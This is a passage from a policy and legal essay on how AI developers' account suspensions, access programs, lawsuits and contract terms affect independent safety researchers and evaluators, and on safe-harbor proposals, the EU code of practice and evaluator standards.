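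The trade looks good if the two extra abusers want phishing emails, but might look terrible if one is trying to make a biological weapon. People who can fool a university are probably more capable than the average abuser. A developer could reasonably exclude the most dangerous subjects from the general safe harbor.

A technical safe harbor protects the account but leaves the model's safeguards on. An impostor would still have to get past them, and would gain mainly the chance to keep trying. That can be an advantage, because persistent attackers sometimes succeed, but registration limits it. For example, an impostor who had registered a study of dieting advice would lose protection as soon as they asked about pathogens.

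Criminals could also steal a registered researcher's API key. Developers can reduce that risk by making keys expire quickly and requiring strong login checks, as Anthropic already does for some vetted customers.

### Researcher programs and bug bounties

By 2026, developers offered researchers several kinds of help, but little of it protected their accounts. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants of up to $1,000 in API credits for people at universities, research organizations and nonprofits. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and estimates that successful applicants will wait another four to six weeks for their credits. Someone who applied just after the March review might not receive them until July.

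OpenAI (2025) invited applicants to study how people could misuse its models and what kinds of red teaming might help. But participants must still follow the ordinary usage policies, which forbid "unsolicited safety testing", and it isn't clear whether an approved application makes a test solicited. In the FAQ, OpenAI tells researchers who think it banned them because of their research that it supports responsible safety research, that its policies still apply to them, and that they should appeal through the help center.

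Anthropic has a similar program for AI safety and alignment research. As of 2025, it offered free API credits but no access to unreleased models. Credits from either company make research cheaper, but they can also leave a researcher more dependent on the company under study, because a suspended researcher could lose the grant as well as the account.

Bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, give researchers clearer permission. Anthropic invited experienced red teamers to look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but runs private campaigns on particular dangers. The developer chooses the subject and often the participants, so these programs don't protect researchers who pursue unwelcome questions of their own.

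### Vetted access to stronger models

Developers have done much more for people who use AI in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that cybersecurity teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable, through the company's two verification programs.

The cybersecurity program has three levels, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Individuals, including independent researchers, can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. They need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. Organizations can apply for Red Team Access, which covers authorized attacks on computer systems, and Anthropic aims to answer them within two weeks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the highest level.

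Approved users can contest mistakes. Fintable (2026) published an approval email from September in which Anthropic offered a form for reporting false positives and promised to review the specific block. Many suspended users get less help than this. Approval doesn't remove every safeguard, and some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain off limits at every level.

OpenAI runs comparable programs for biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Its trusted access program requires proof of identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission.

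These programs weaken the objection about impostors. If Anthropic can vet a person well enough in two days to relax its cybersecurity safeguards for them, it should be able to vet someone who only wants to keep an account open while testing whether Claude gives bad medical advice.

However, the programs are a poor substitute for a technical safe harbor because they are meant for people who use the model as a tool. Red Team Access lets a company use Claude to attack computer systems but, despite its name, doesn't permit the company to attack Claude's own safeguards. The ordinary usage policy still applies in full, including the ban on jailbreaking without prior authorization.

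| Arrangement | Who vets researchers | What they get | Protection from suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safe harbor, as proposed by Longpre and colleagues | Universities, nonprofits or government bodies | Permission to test a public model for any harmful behavior | Reasons for a suspension, and ideally an independent appeal |
| OpenAI's researcher program | OpenAI | Up to $1,000 in credits | The ordinary appeal to OpenAI |
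| Anthropic's cybersecurity program | Anthropic, with the US government at the highest level | Fewer blocks on cybersecurity work | Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation |
| OpenAI's biology access | OpenAI | A less restricted service for approved institutions | Usage policies and monitoring still apply |

### Another permission to lose

Vetted access protects researchers from filters that mistake professional work for an attack, a common problem, but it can also give the developer more leverage over them. A researcher who builds a project around Mythos can't easily finish it on the public model, and Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This is better than an earlier version of the page, which reserved the same right without requiring a violation. But Anthropic still decides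 what counts as a violation, and a rejected applicant can only apply again after seven days.

Approved users also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, though some organizations are exempt. This is a reasonable precaution for a model with these abilities. Yet it means a developer could learn about a critical study from the researcher's prompts, weeks before publication. There is no public evidence that Anthropic uses the data this way, but a nervous researcher might still choose milder tests.

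The invented reviewer from the earlier calculation shows why an independent appeal matters more than a special grant of access. Softening a report protected access worth 0.52 to that reviewer, at a risk to reputation of 0.50. If vetted access to a stronger model doubled what the reviewer could lose, softening would protect 1.04 and be much more tempting. If the reviewer kept ordinary access but an independent body reversed three-quarters of all suspensions, softening would protect only 0.13 and would no longer be worthwhile.

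An agreement with a developer cannot protect researchers' access to a model if a government cuts it off. In 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 because of US export controls, and later restored it for some American organizations with the government's approval. Newsday (2026) reported that OpenAI temporarily limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the Trump administration's request. Appealing to the developer would not have helped a researcher shut out by either decision.

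## Legal risk and legal safe harbors

A developer that closes a researcher's account can also sue the researcher, and a prosecutor could in principle bring charges. No AI developer appears to have sued anyone for testing the safety of a public model. But a lawsuit could harm a graduate student far more than losing an account, so the risk of one may affect what the student tests or publishes even if the developer would probably lose.

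Most leading developers are based in the United States, where a researcher who breaks their terms of service could be sued for breach of contract or for bypassing a technical lock on copyrighted material, and could be sued or prosecuted for unauthorized computer access.

### Breach of contract

A customer who accepts a developer's terms enters a contract with the developer. If the terms forbid jailbreaking and a researcher jailbreaks the model, the developer can easily prove the breach because its own logs record the prompts. But it would struggle to prove that the breach cost it money, because the researcher paid for the tests and the model works just as well for other customers.

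The developer's larger loss would usually come from bad publicity. But a company that sues over a damaging statement normally has to show that it was false, and courts are wary of letting companies avoid that requirement by suing for breach of contract instead. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 also voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individual customers from publishing honest assessments of a product. The ban in Anthropic's consumer terms on uses that cause it "reputational harms" might therefore be unenforceable against an accurate study. The Act wouldn't excuse a researcher who broke other rules while running the tests.

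Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. hiQ Labs, a data company, copied public profiles from LinkedIn. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with hiQ on hacking law at an early stage of the case. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. A court might be more lenient with an academic, since hiQ was running a business on the data, but the academic would still need a lawyer.

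### Unauthorized access to a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits people from obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. If breaking a website's terms made access unauthorized, a psychologist who tested ChatGPT by posing as a depressed user could be committing a federal crime.

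Researchers who study discrimination took this problem to court in *Sandvig v. Barr*. They wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites, but feared prosecution for breaking the sites' terms, which banned false information. In March 2020, Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking a public website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. He dismissed the case because the researchers' plan wasn't a crime under that reading. Other courts don't have to follow a district court's decision.

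The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate in a police database for money. His job gave him access to the database, but department rules forbade using it this way. The Court held 6–3 that people exceed their authorized access only if they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. People who use permitted access for a forbidden purpose, as Van Buren did, do not exceed it.

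A researcher with a working API account has permission to send prompts and read the answers, so under *Van Buren*, asking a question that the usage policy forbids probably doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law is less clear on jailbreaking. A developer could argue that a safety filter closes off part of its system, especially if the attack extracts something the developer deliberately keeps from customers, such as a model's hidden reasoning. The Supreme Court also left open whether only technical barriers can put an area off limits, or whether contracts and policies can too.

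Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the law on attacks against AI models is complicated. They also point out that OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, alleged that the newspaper's research on its models amounted to hacking. OpenAI did not sue the newspaper for hacking, but a researcher who had used similar prompts would have reason to worry.

The legal risk rises sharply once a developer has told someone to stop using its system. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorized access. A suspended researcher who finishes a study through a colleague's account could be in much the same position.

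A more recent Ninth Circuit ruling probably doesn't help that researcher. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent could act for customers on Amazon's website. On August 4, 2026, the court lifted an order blocking the agent, reasoning that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers," according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The case then went back to the lower court, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The court's reasoning may protect a company that makes software for testing chatbots, but a researcher who runs that software is the user.

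Under a Justice Department policy of May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy also states that breaking terms of service, or creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, is not enough on its own to justify federal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). But the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or private companies, and the department can change it. Its definition of protected research also refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include a chatbot's tendency to encourage delusions.

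### Getting around technical protections

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. A company that wins a claim can choose to receive damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proving its losses. If a court counted a researcher's 500 jailbreak attempts as 500 acts, the researcher would owe between $100,000 and $1.25 million.

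That outcome is unlikely for most red teaming. A chatbot's refusal to discuss weapons limits what it will produce, and getting past that refusal doesn't normally give anyone access to the model's code. A developer would have a better claim against someone who defeated a protection to extract copyrighted text. Courts take circumvention claims seriously in AI disputes. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that a federal judge in California let video creators proceed with their suit against ByteDance, finding it plausible that the company had evaded some of YouTube's protections to collect training data. That case is about copying videos, though, and offers little guidance on sending prompts.

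Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201. The review that ended in October 2024 included a petition for an exemption covering research on bias in generative AI, and supporters wanted it to cover other harmful behavior too. The Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office recognized the value of the research but found that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from developers' control over their own services, including the power to close accounts. An exemption wouldn't have removed those obstacles.

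The decision gives researchers some reassurance because it suggests that much of their work doesn't involve circumvention, but a developer could still argue otherwise in court. An older exemption for security research is of limited use because testing a program on someone else's computer requires the owner's authorization, and the leading commercial models run on developers' computers. The current exemptions last until October 2027, so supporters of a broader one can try again in the next review.

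### X's lawsuit against a critic

A weak legal claim can still cause a lot of trouble. In 2023, for example, X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had criticized X over hate speech and false information. According to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*, X alleged that the group's reports had scared away advertisers. X claimed that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by "scraping", or using software to collect posts, and had violated an anti-hacking law. It also accused CCDH of causing Brandwatch, a social media analysis company, to break its contract with X.

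CCDH accepted X's terms when it opened an account in 2019. The terms banned scraping without permission but didn't define "scraping", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's order in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*. AI researchers similarly have to guess how broadly a developer will interpret phrases like "unsolicited safety testing".

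Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's case against CCDH in March 2024. X wanted tens of millions of dollars, but Breyer held that it couldn't recover losses caused by other people's independent reactions to CCDH's publications, according to Communications Litigation Today's *Dismissal of X's Suit 'Huge Win' for Holding Social Media Accountable* (2024). The hacking claim failed because X hadn't described the kind of technological harm the CFAA requires. Breyer concluded that X had sued to punish the nonprofit for its speech.

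California's anti-SLAPP law helped CCDH by letting courts quickly dismiss certain claims aimed at speech on public issues. Defendants who win dismissal this way can usually recover their legal fees on those claims. The law doesn't cover federal claims, such as those under the CFAA.

X appealed. In a brief to the Ninth Circuit, EFF (2024), a digital rights group, argued that X couldn't recover damages for harm to its reputation just by alleging that someone had broken its scraping rule. The court had heard the appeal by the start of October 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that CCDH and a second nonprofit could be liable for publishing true information. News outlets had reported no decision by early December, more than three years after X sued.

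CCDH has won so far, but it has faced a claim for tens of millions of dollars throughout those years. A reviewer with a staff of five might agree to drop a finding to avoid that. In October 2025, the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from federal courts in the western states, ruled that defendants who lose an anti-SLAPP motion can't appeal immediately (Haynes Boone, *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal*, 2025). Critics sued in those courts may now have to pay for months of exchanging documents and questioning witnesses before a higher court considers whether the case should have gone ahead.

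AI developers have less need to sue than X did. Closing an account is cheaper than suing and attracts less attention, which may be why researchers complain about suspensions rather than lawsuits.

### The legal safe harbor proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbor to accompany their plan for protecting accounts. A developer would promise not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research under its published policy on reporting flaws. The proposed wording covers each of the main claims. The developer would:

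- waive any terms of service that would otherwise forbid the research
- treat the research as "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws
- make no claim under the DMCA for circumventing its protections

If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith. In return, the researcher would have the same duties as under the technical safe harbor, including reporting flaws promptly and handling other people's data carefully. The research could cover any model behavior, including output that the usage policy forbids.

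Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the developer not have sole discretion to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that discretion for themselves in the policies the group reviewed. Researchers most need protection when the company dislikes their results, but a company with that discretion could then withdraw it even if they had followed every rule.

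Under the proposal, a researcher would have to be able to justify their conduct afterward, in court if necessary. If a researcher found a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to steal a car, reported it the next day and published after 90 days, the messages and dates would show that they had kept to the policy. Someone who found the same prompt and sold it to thieves would get no protection, even if they worked at a university.

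A legal safe harbor covers people whom an application process might exclude. Reid Southen, the artist whose accounts Midjourney suspended, belonged to no research institution, but the protection would depend on how Southen tested the image generator. However, a researcher can't be certain that the protection applies until a dispute has begun. If a developer sues anyway, the researcher has to hire a lawyer, although a clear written promise should make the case much easier to win.

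A developer can waive only its own legal claims. If a researcher got an image generator to reproduce a film character, the studio could still sue over copyright. Some tests, such as deliberately generating sexual images of children to see whether a filter stops them, could be crimes whatever the developer promises. Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, protection for this kind of testing. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) later pointed out in a memo to policymakers, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but hadn't yet done the same for AI safety research.

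### Reporting a flaw to every developer it affects

A 2025 follow-up by many of the same researchers, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, dealt with what happens after someone finds a flaw. In software security, finders know what to put in a report, many companies publish rules for receiving one, and coordinating bodies can alert every company whose products share the problem. The paper argued that AI lagged far behind software security and proposed three changes.

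Researchers would follow shared rules on acceptable testing and submit a standard report covering the system, the flaw and how to reproduce it. Developers would run disclosure programs that accept reports of a wide range of flaws, harmful behavior as well as security holes, and would offer legal safe harbors to the people who report them. New infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, including other developers and companies that build products on the same model.

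Coordination between developers matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. A researcher who wants to check four chatbots may have to break four sets of terms, and one developer's promise not to sue wouldn't bind the other three. Telling only the company least likely to sue would be safer for the researcher, but users of the other three chatbots would remain exposed to the flaw.

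A shared reporting system would also make it harder for a reviewer to drop a reported flaw later to please the developer, because a coordinating body would have a dated record of it outside the developer's control. The reviewer could still leave a flaw out of the first report.

### What companies promise now

Most company safe harbors at first protected people who look for conventional security holes, and many still cover only them. In 2024, however, OpenAI added protection for academic safety research in response to Longpre and colleagues. An academic who studied whether ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice would therefore have had a better claim to protection than a journalist who did the same study.

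OpenAI's public invitation still centers on security. The company encourages "responsible vulnerability research" and asks people to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws. That description clearly covers a researcher who has found a way to steal another user's conversations, but it may not cover one who has found that the model flatters users who are making terrible decisions.

IBM, which also develops AI models, published a safe harbor for good-faith security research in February 2025. Its definition of such research resembles the Justice Department's, but the department asks researchers to avoid harm to individuals and the public, while IBM (2025) asks them to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". The phrase concerns how researchers carry out their tests, so it probably doesn't cover embarrassment from an accurate report, though a cautious researcher might not want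 to rely on that interpretation.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for finding flaws, announced the *Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, which it describes as a shared standard that gives researchers clear authorization and legal protection (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, the framework extends the approach of the Justice Department's policy to AI safety and to unintended behavior that can affect security. The framework covers more than an ordinary security policy, but it isn't clear that research on flattery or political bias would qualify.

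The framework protects researchers only from companies that adopt it. It may also leave room for disputes over good faith, as HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research does. In that version, HackerOne tells organizations and researchers who disagree to look to common best practices in security research. That is better than letting the company decide alone, but best practices for testing an AI model's behavior are much less settled than those for testing a website's login page.

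### The European commitment against retaliation

Several large developers have made a broader promise in Europe. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those that could pose "systemic" risks. The risks it specifies are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people.

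The commitment appears in Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers monitoring models after release. Developers that sign must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market. They must also provide the model's reasoning, if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards against the risk under study, such as a helpful-only model. Models that the code treats as similarly safe to, or safer than, an established reference model are exempt.

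This is far more than an ordinary API account offers. An evaluator studying biological risks could compare the public model with one that doesn't refuse, and read the reasoning behind both models' answers. The developer can't train its models on the evaluator's tests without permission, and can use the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk.

Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. "Technical" retaliation presumably includes closing an account, so the promise covers ground that legal safe harbors leave out. It applies as long as evaluators meet five conditions:

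- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission.
- They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They do not deliberately use the access to do anything that seriously endangers the public.
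- They do not use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or others.
- They follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

The code limits how long a developer can use the last condition to keep a finding quiet. The developer's disclosure procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after the developer learns of the finding. The usual period in the proposal by Longpre and colleagues is 90 days. A developer can claim more time if this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would substantially increase a systemic risk. The measure doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over that exception, so an evaluator who thinks a developer is stalling may have to either wait or publish and risk losing the protection.

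The fourth condition could also have caused trouble, because a warning that "we will publish on May 1" might sound like a threat. The code prevents this by stating that disclosure under a policy and timetable agreed in advance doesn't count as coercion.

The promise protects the independent external evaluators whom developers select and give access to. Developers must publish suitable criteria for judging applications, which makes arbitrary rejections easier to challenge. But an uninvited researcher with an ordinary account probably can't rely on the measure, and neither can someone studying whether a chatbot gives bad dieting advice, unless the problem amounts to a systemic risk. The measure applies to models already on the market, so it doesn't guarantee anyone access to a developer's next model before release.

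### Who signed, and who can enforce it

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the promise to evaluators. Meta isn't on the list. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. According to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under the rules on systemic risk.

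Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the AI Act. A company that follows the code can use it to show compliance, and one that doesn't sign must show it some other way. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their availability. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

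An evaluator who suffered retaliation would still have a fairly indirect remedy. The act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't mention retaliation against evaluators. The Commission would probably have to treat the broken promise as evidence that the developer had failed in those wider duties. Closing a single account seems unlikely to bring a fine near the maximum.

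Evaluators can at least complain to the Commission. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that anyone may file a complaint about suspected violations that fall under the Commission's AI Office. But a complaint doesn't restore access while the office investigates, and Measure 3.5 gives evaluators no compensation. The office may also lack the staff to pursue small disputes. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

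### A right not to be sued is not a right to return

A legal safe harbor addresses a reviewer's fear of being sued, but the fear of losing access could also lead a reviewer to soften a report. A developer that promises never to sue METR can still choose not to invite METR to test its next model, and under most agreements this isn't a breach of contract.

The EU code comes closer to protecting future access, since refusing an evaluator because of its last report could count as retaliation. But the evaluator would have to show that the report was the reason. Suppose a developer gives five groups access to one model and four to the next, leaving out the group that wrote the harshest report. The developer could say that four was "an adequate number" and that the others better met its criteria. Unless someone had written down the real reason, the Commission would find it hard to prove that the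 developer left the group out because of its report.

The earlier example of the invented reviewer shows how much a promise not to sue can achieve. By softening its report, the reviewer protected access worth 0.52 and risked 0.50 in reputation. Suppose a blunt report also carried a 2% chance of a lawsuit, which would be a loss of 5 for the reviewer, and a softened report carried no such risk. Avoiding the lawsuit risk would add 0.10 to the value of softening, raising it to 0.62. A reliable legal safe harbor would bring the value back to 0.52, but the reviewer would still do slightly better by softening, because the developer could still end its access.

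## Ways to make access harder to withdraw

A reviewer has less reason to soften a report if the developer can't respond to its conclusions by ending the reviewer's access. Professional standards, contracts and laws can all limit the developer's power to do so. They differ in who can still end access and on what grounds, and in their drawbacks.

### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organizations. The forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

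SecureBio helped write AEF-1, a standard under which evaluators should obtain enough access and resources for the job and keep control of their methods, analysis and writing. SecureBio's published working terms are partly meant to meet this standard.

The developer must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose other conflicts of interest, such as holding shares in the developer or having staff who also work for it.

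AEF-1 is easy to adopt, and it gives evaluators a common position in negotiations, because a developer that wants an independent evaluation will hear similar demands from every member. But the standard binds only evaluators. If a developer refuses to meet the standard's conditions, an evaluator can report the shortfall or turn down the work. The developer can still end access for any reason its contract allows, including dislike of the evaluator's last report.

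### The Forum's letter and Bak-Coleman's objection

The AI Evaluator Forum asked more of developers in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on September 18, 2026, six days after Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and more than 100 others signed the letter, which called for developers to host several independent organizations, give them the access of highly privileged employees, and let them publish with only narrow redactions.

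The letter also asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. Its two examples of protection are safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that evaluators can count on after a harsh report. It doesn't mention a right to return for later evaluations. Withdrawing an invitation could easily count as retaliation, but a developer that let an agreement lapse could claim it had complied with the letter's request.

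Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, thinks its members are too close to the industry to be called independent. In his November post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he pointed to shared funders and to people who had moved between AI companies and evaluation groups. People involved in the Forum's work cited AEF-1 in response, and it became the subject of a second post.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 "cannot address future access as a lever shaping current evaluations." The post opens with an invented evaluator, Andy, who is reviewing his sister's AI company when she offers him a job. He worries that he will lose the job and any later invitation unless his evaluation is glowing, so he writes a favorable one. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch this problem.

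The objection is right about access. The checklist covers ties that exist during the evaluation, which don't include an evaluator's hope of returning. Adding a question about that hope wouldn't achieve much, because nearly every evaluator would answer yes. A narrower question would be more useful, such as whether the evaluator has an access request or renewal pending with the developer. Transluce, which hopes to begin a broader assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, would have to answer yes while writing its first report.

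Other fields exclude people with conflicts of interest from decisions. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, under which an expert with a relevant tie can discuss a recommendation but can't vote on it. Such rules wouldn't work for AI safety reviews, since almost everyone qualified to test unreleased models wants to test the next one.

The Forum's letter comes closest to a reply, though it was written before the objection. It presents AEF-1 as one example of the terms evaluators need and concedes that "far more work will be necessary". It also calls for such conditions to be codified and enforced, which a voluntary checklist for evaluators can't do alone.

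### Contract terms that survive a harsh report

A contract can bind the developer directly. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal led by Miles Brundage, calls for standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. Standard terms would also make it easier to notice when a developer had removed a clause that protected the reviewer.

The length of the agreement is the simplest thing to change. Charnock and colleagues compare assessments of fixed length, assessments that continue until the evaluators have answered agreed questions, and a continuous presence. They favor the last because developers' internal systems change quickly. They also warn that developers may commission one-off reviews mainly when they expect good results. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI at first planned to host the evaluators for two days. The evaluators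 eventually got six, which required OpenAI to agree to more visits.

A fixed term of several years protects a reviewer well at first, but the protection weakens as the term runs out. The hypothetical reviewer in the earlier calculation risked 0.50 in reputation by softening a report and protected access worth 0.52. A new two-year guarantee cut the value of the access at stake to 0.33. That value would rise to 0.42 after one year and return to 0.52 on the last day of the contract. The reviewer would then be tempted to soften any report due out just before renewal.

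A rolling contract would avoid this. If the developer could end the agreement only by giving two years' notice, the reviewer would always have two years of access ahead of it, and the figure would stay at 0.33. But the developer would have to spend two years hosting a reviewer it no longer wanted, which is a long time in this industry. Even six months' notice would help a reviewer finish its work and publish while it still had access.

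Notice periods need exceptions, but a badly written exception could cancel the protection. A developer should be able to act at once if a reviewer leaks secrets, breaks security rules, or goes well outside the agreed scope. The contract could list these grounds and explicitly exclude findings, reasonable methods and permitted public criticism. It would also have to specify who decides whether a reviewer has broken the rules. If the developer alone decides, it can find a minor violation after any report it dislikes. An arbitrator could instead rule within a few weeks, and the reviewer could keep working on less sensitive material until then.

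Courts are a poor substitute for an arbitrator. A nonprofit with 35 employees would have to sue one of the richest companies in the world, and might win a small sum long after the model it wanted to test had become obsolete.

### Public notice when access ends

A developer can let an access agreement lapse quietly because nobody has to announce it. By contrast, US financial regulation requires a public company that changes auditors to disclose the change within four business days, state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe certain recent disagreements between them. The company must also ask the former auditor to state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account.

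Developers and safety reviewers could agree to issue a similar notice when an arrangement ends. It would give the date, the side that ended the arrangement and the reason, and each side could add a short statement. It should also cover decisions not to renew, since these are the easiest way to drop a critic. The Hugging Face investigation offers a small precedent. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. A contract could protect a notice of termination in the same way. Apollo Research already has the right to describe its working conditions at OpenAI, so such a notice would modestly extend what OpenAI has accepted.

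With notice, the developer can still end access, but doing so is more embarrassing. Suppose notice lowers the hypothetical reviewer's chance of losing access over a blunt report from 15% to 10%. Softening the report would then protect access worth only 0.32, while the reputational risk would still be 0.50. The main drawback is that ending access for innocent reasons would look suspicious. A developer that wanted to try a three-week pilot with an unfamiliar group might decide against it if stopping would look like retaliation.

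### Several reviewers at once

In October 2026, Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Having several reviewers makes it riskier for any one of them to soften its findings, because another may publish what it left out. This works best if they examine the same things. For example, SecureBio's work on biological risks would reveal little about whether METR had been too lenient in reviewing Anthropic's monitoring.

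The drawback is that the developer can more easily do without any one reviewer. Suppose a second group doing the same tests doubles the chance that the invented reviewer is caught softening a report, from 10% to 20%, but also raises the chance that a blunt report ends its access, from 15% to 25%. Softening then protects access worth 0.92 and risks 1.00, so the reviewer is better off being honest. If the chance of losing access rose to 30% instead, softening would protect 1.12 and again be the better choice.

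Reviewers could avoid that result by holding their access jointly. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests consortia to combine expertise, and a consortium's contract could also bar a developer from dropping one member unless it ended the whole arrangement. The members would need to trust one another, because a leak by one could lead all of them to lose access.

### When developers want a way out

These terms all make it riskier for a developer to give reviewers access, and most developers can still refuse. Charnock and colleagues therefore discuss a concession to developers, an exit clause that would let them block publication of the findings. The public would still learn when and why the review took place. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the clause could keep adverse findings from the public, and they recommend guarantees that developers can't block publication.

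An exit clause might be worth accepting for a first pilot with a developer that would otherwise refuse. It resembles the veto Anthropic held over METR's May review, which METR hoped to avoid in future agreements. But a developer that can suppress a report has even more influence over it than one that can only decline to invite the reviewer back, because a reviewer that wants its work published would have to consider both suppression and the loss of future access.

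Voluntary contracts also leave out the developers that most need scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company that invites evaluators takes on legal and reputational risks that its more secretive competitors avoid. Requiring every developer to provide access would remove that disadvantage.

### Europe's power to evaluate a model

Unlike private reviewers, the European Commission has a legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. Its AI Office can do so if a developer hasn't provided enough information to show whether it is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses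 access risks the same fines as for other breaches of the Act.

The Commission's request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline for the developer to provide it. The Commission decides when the evaluation ends, so a developer that dislikes the experts' early results can't lawfully cut off their access.

In 2026, the Commission published draft rules on the details the Act leaves open, including how the Commission selects the experts. Selection could matter as much as access, because a developer that influences selection could exclude its harshest critics before the work begins. The Act requires the experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A strict interpretation might exclude people whose organizations rely on free tokens from developers. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence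 of outside evaluators, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

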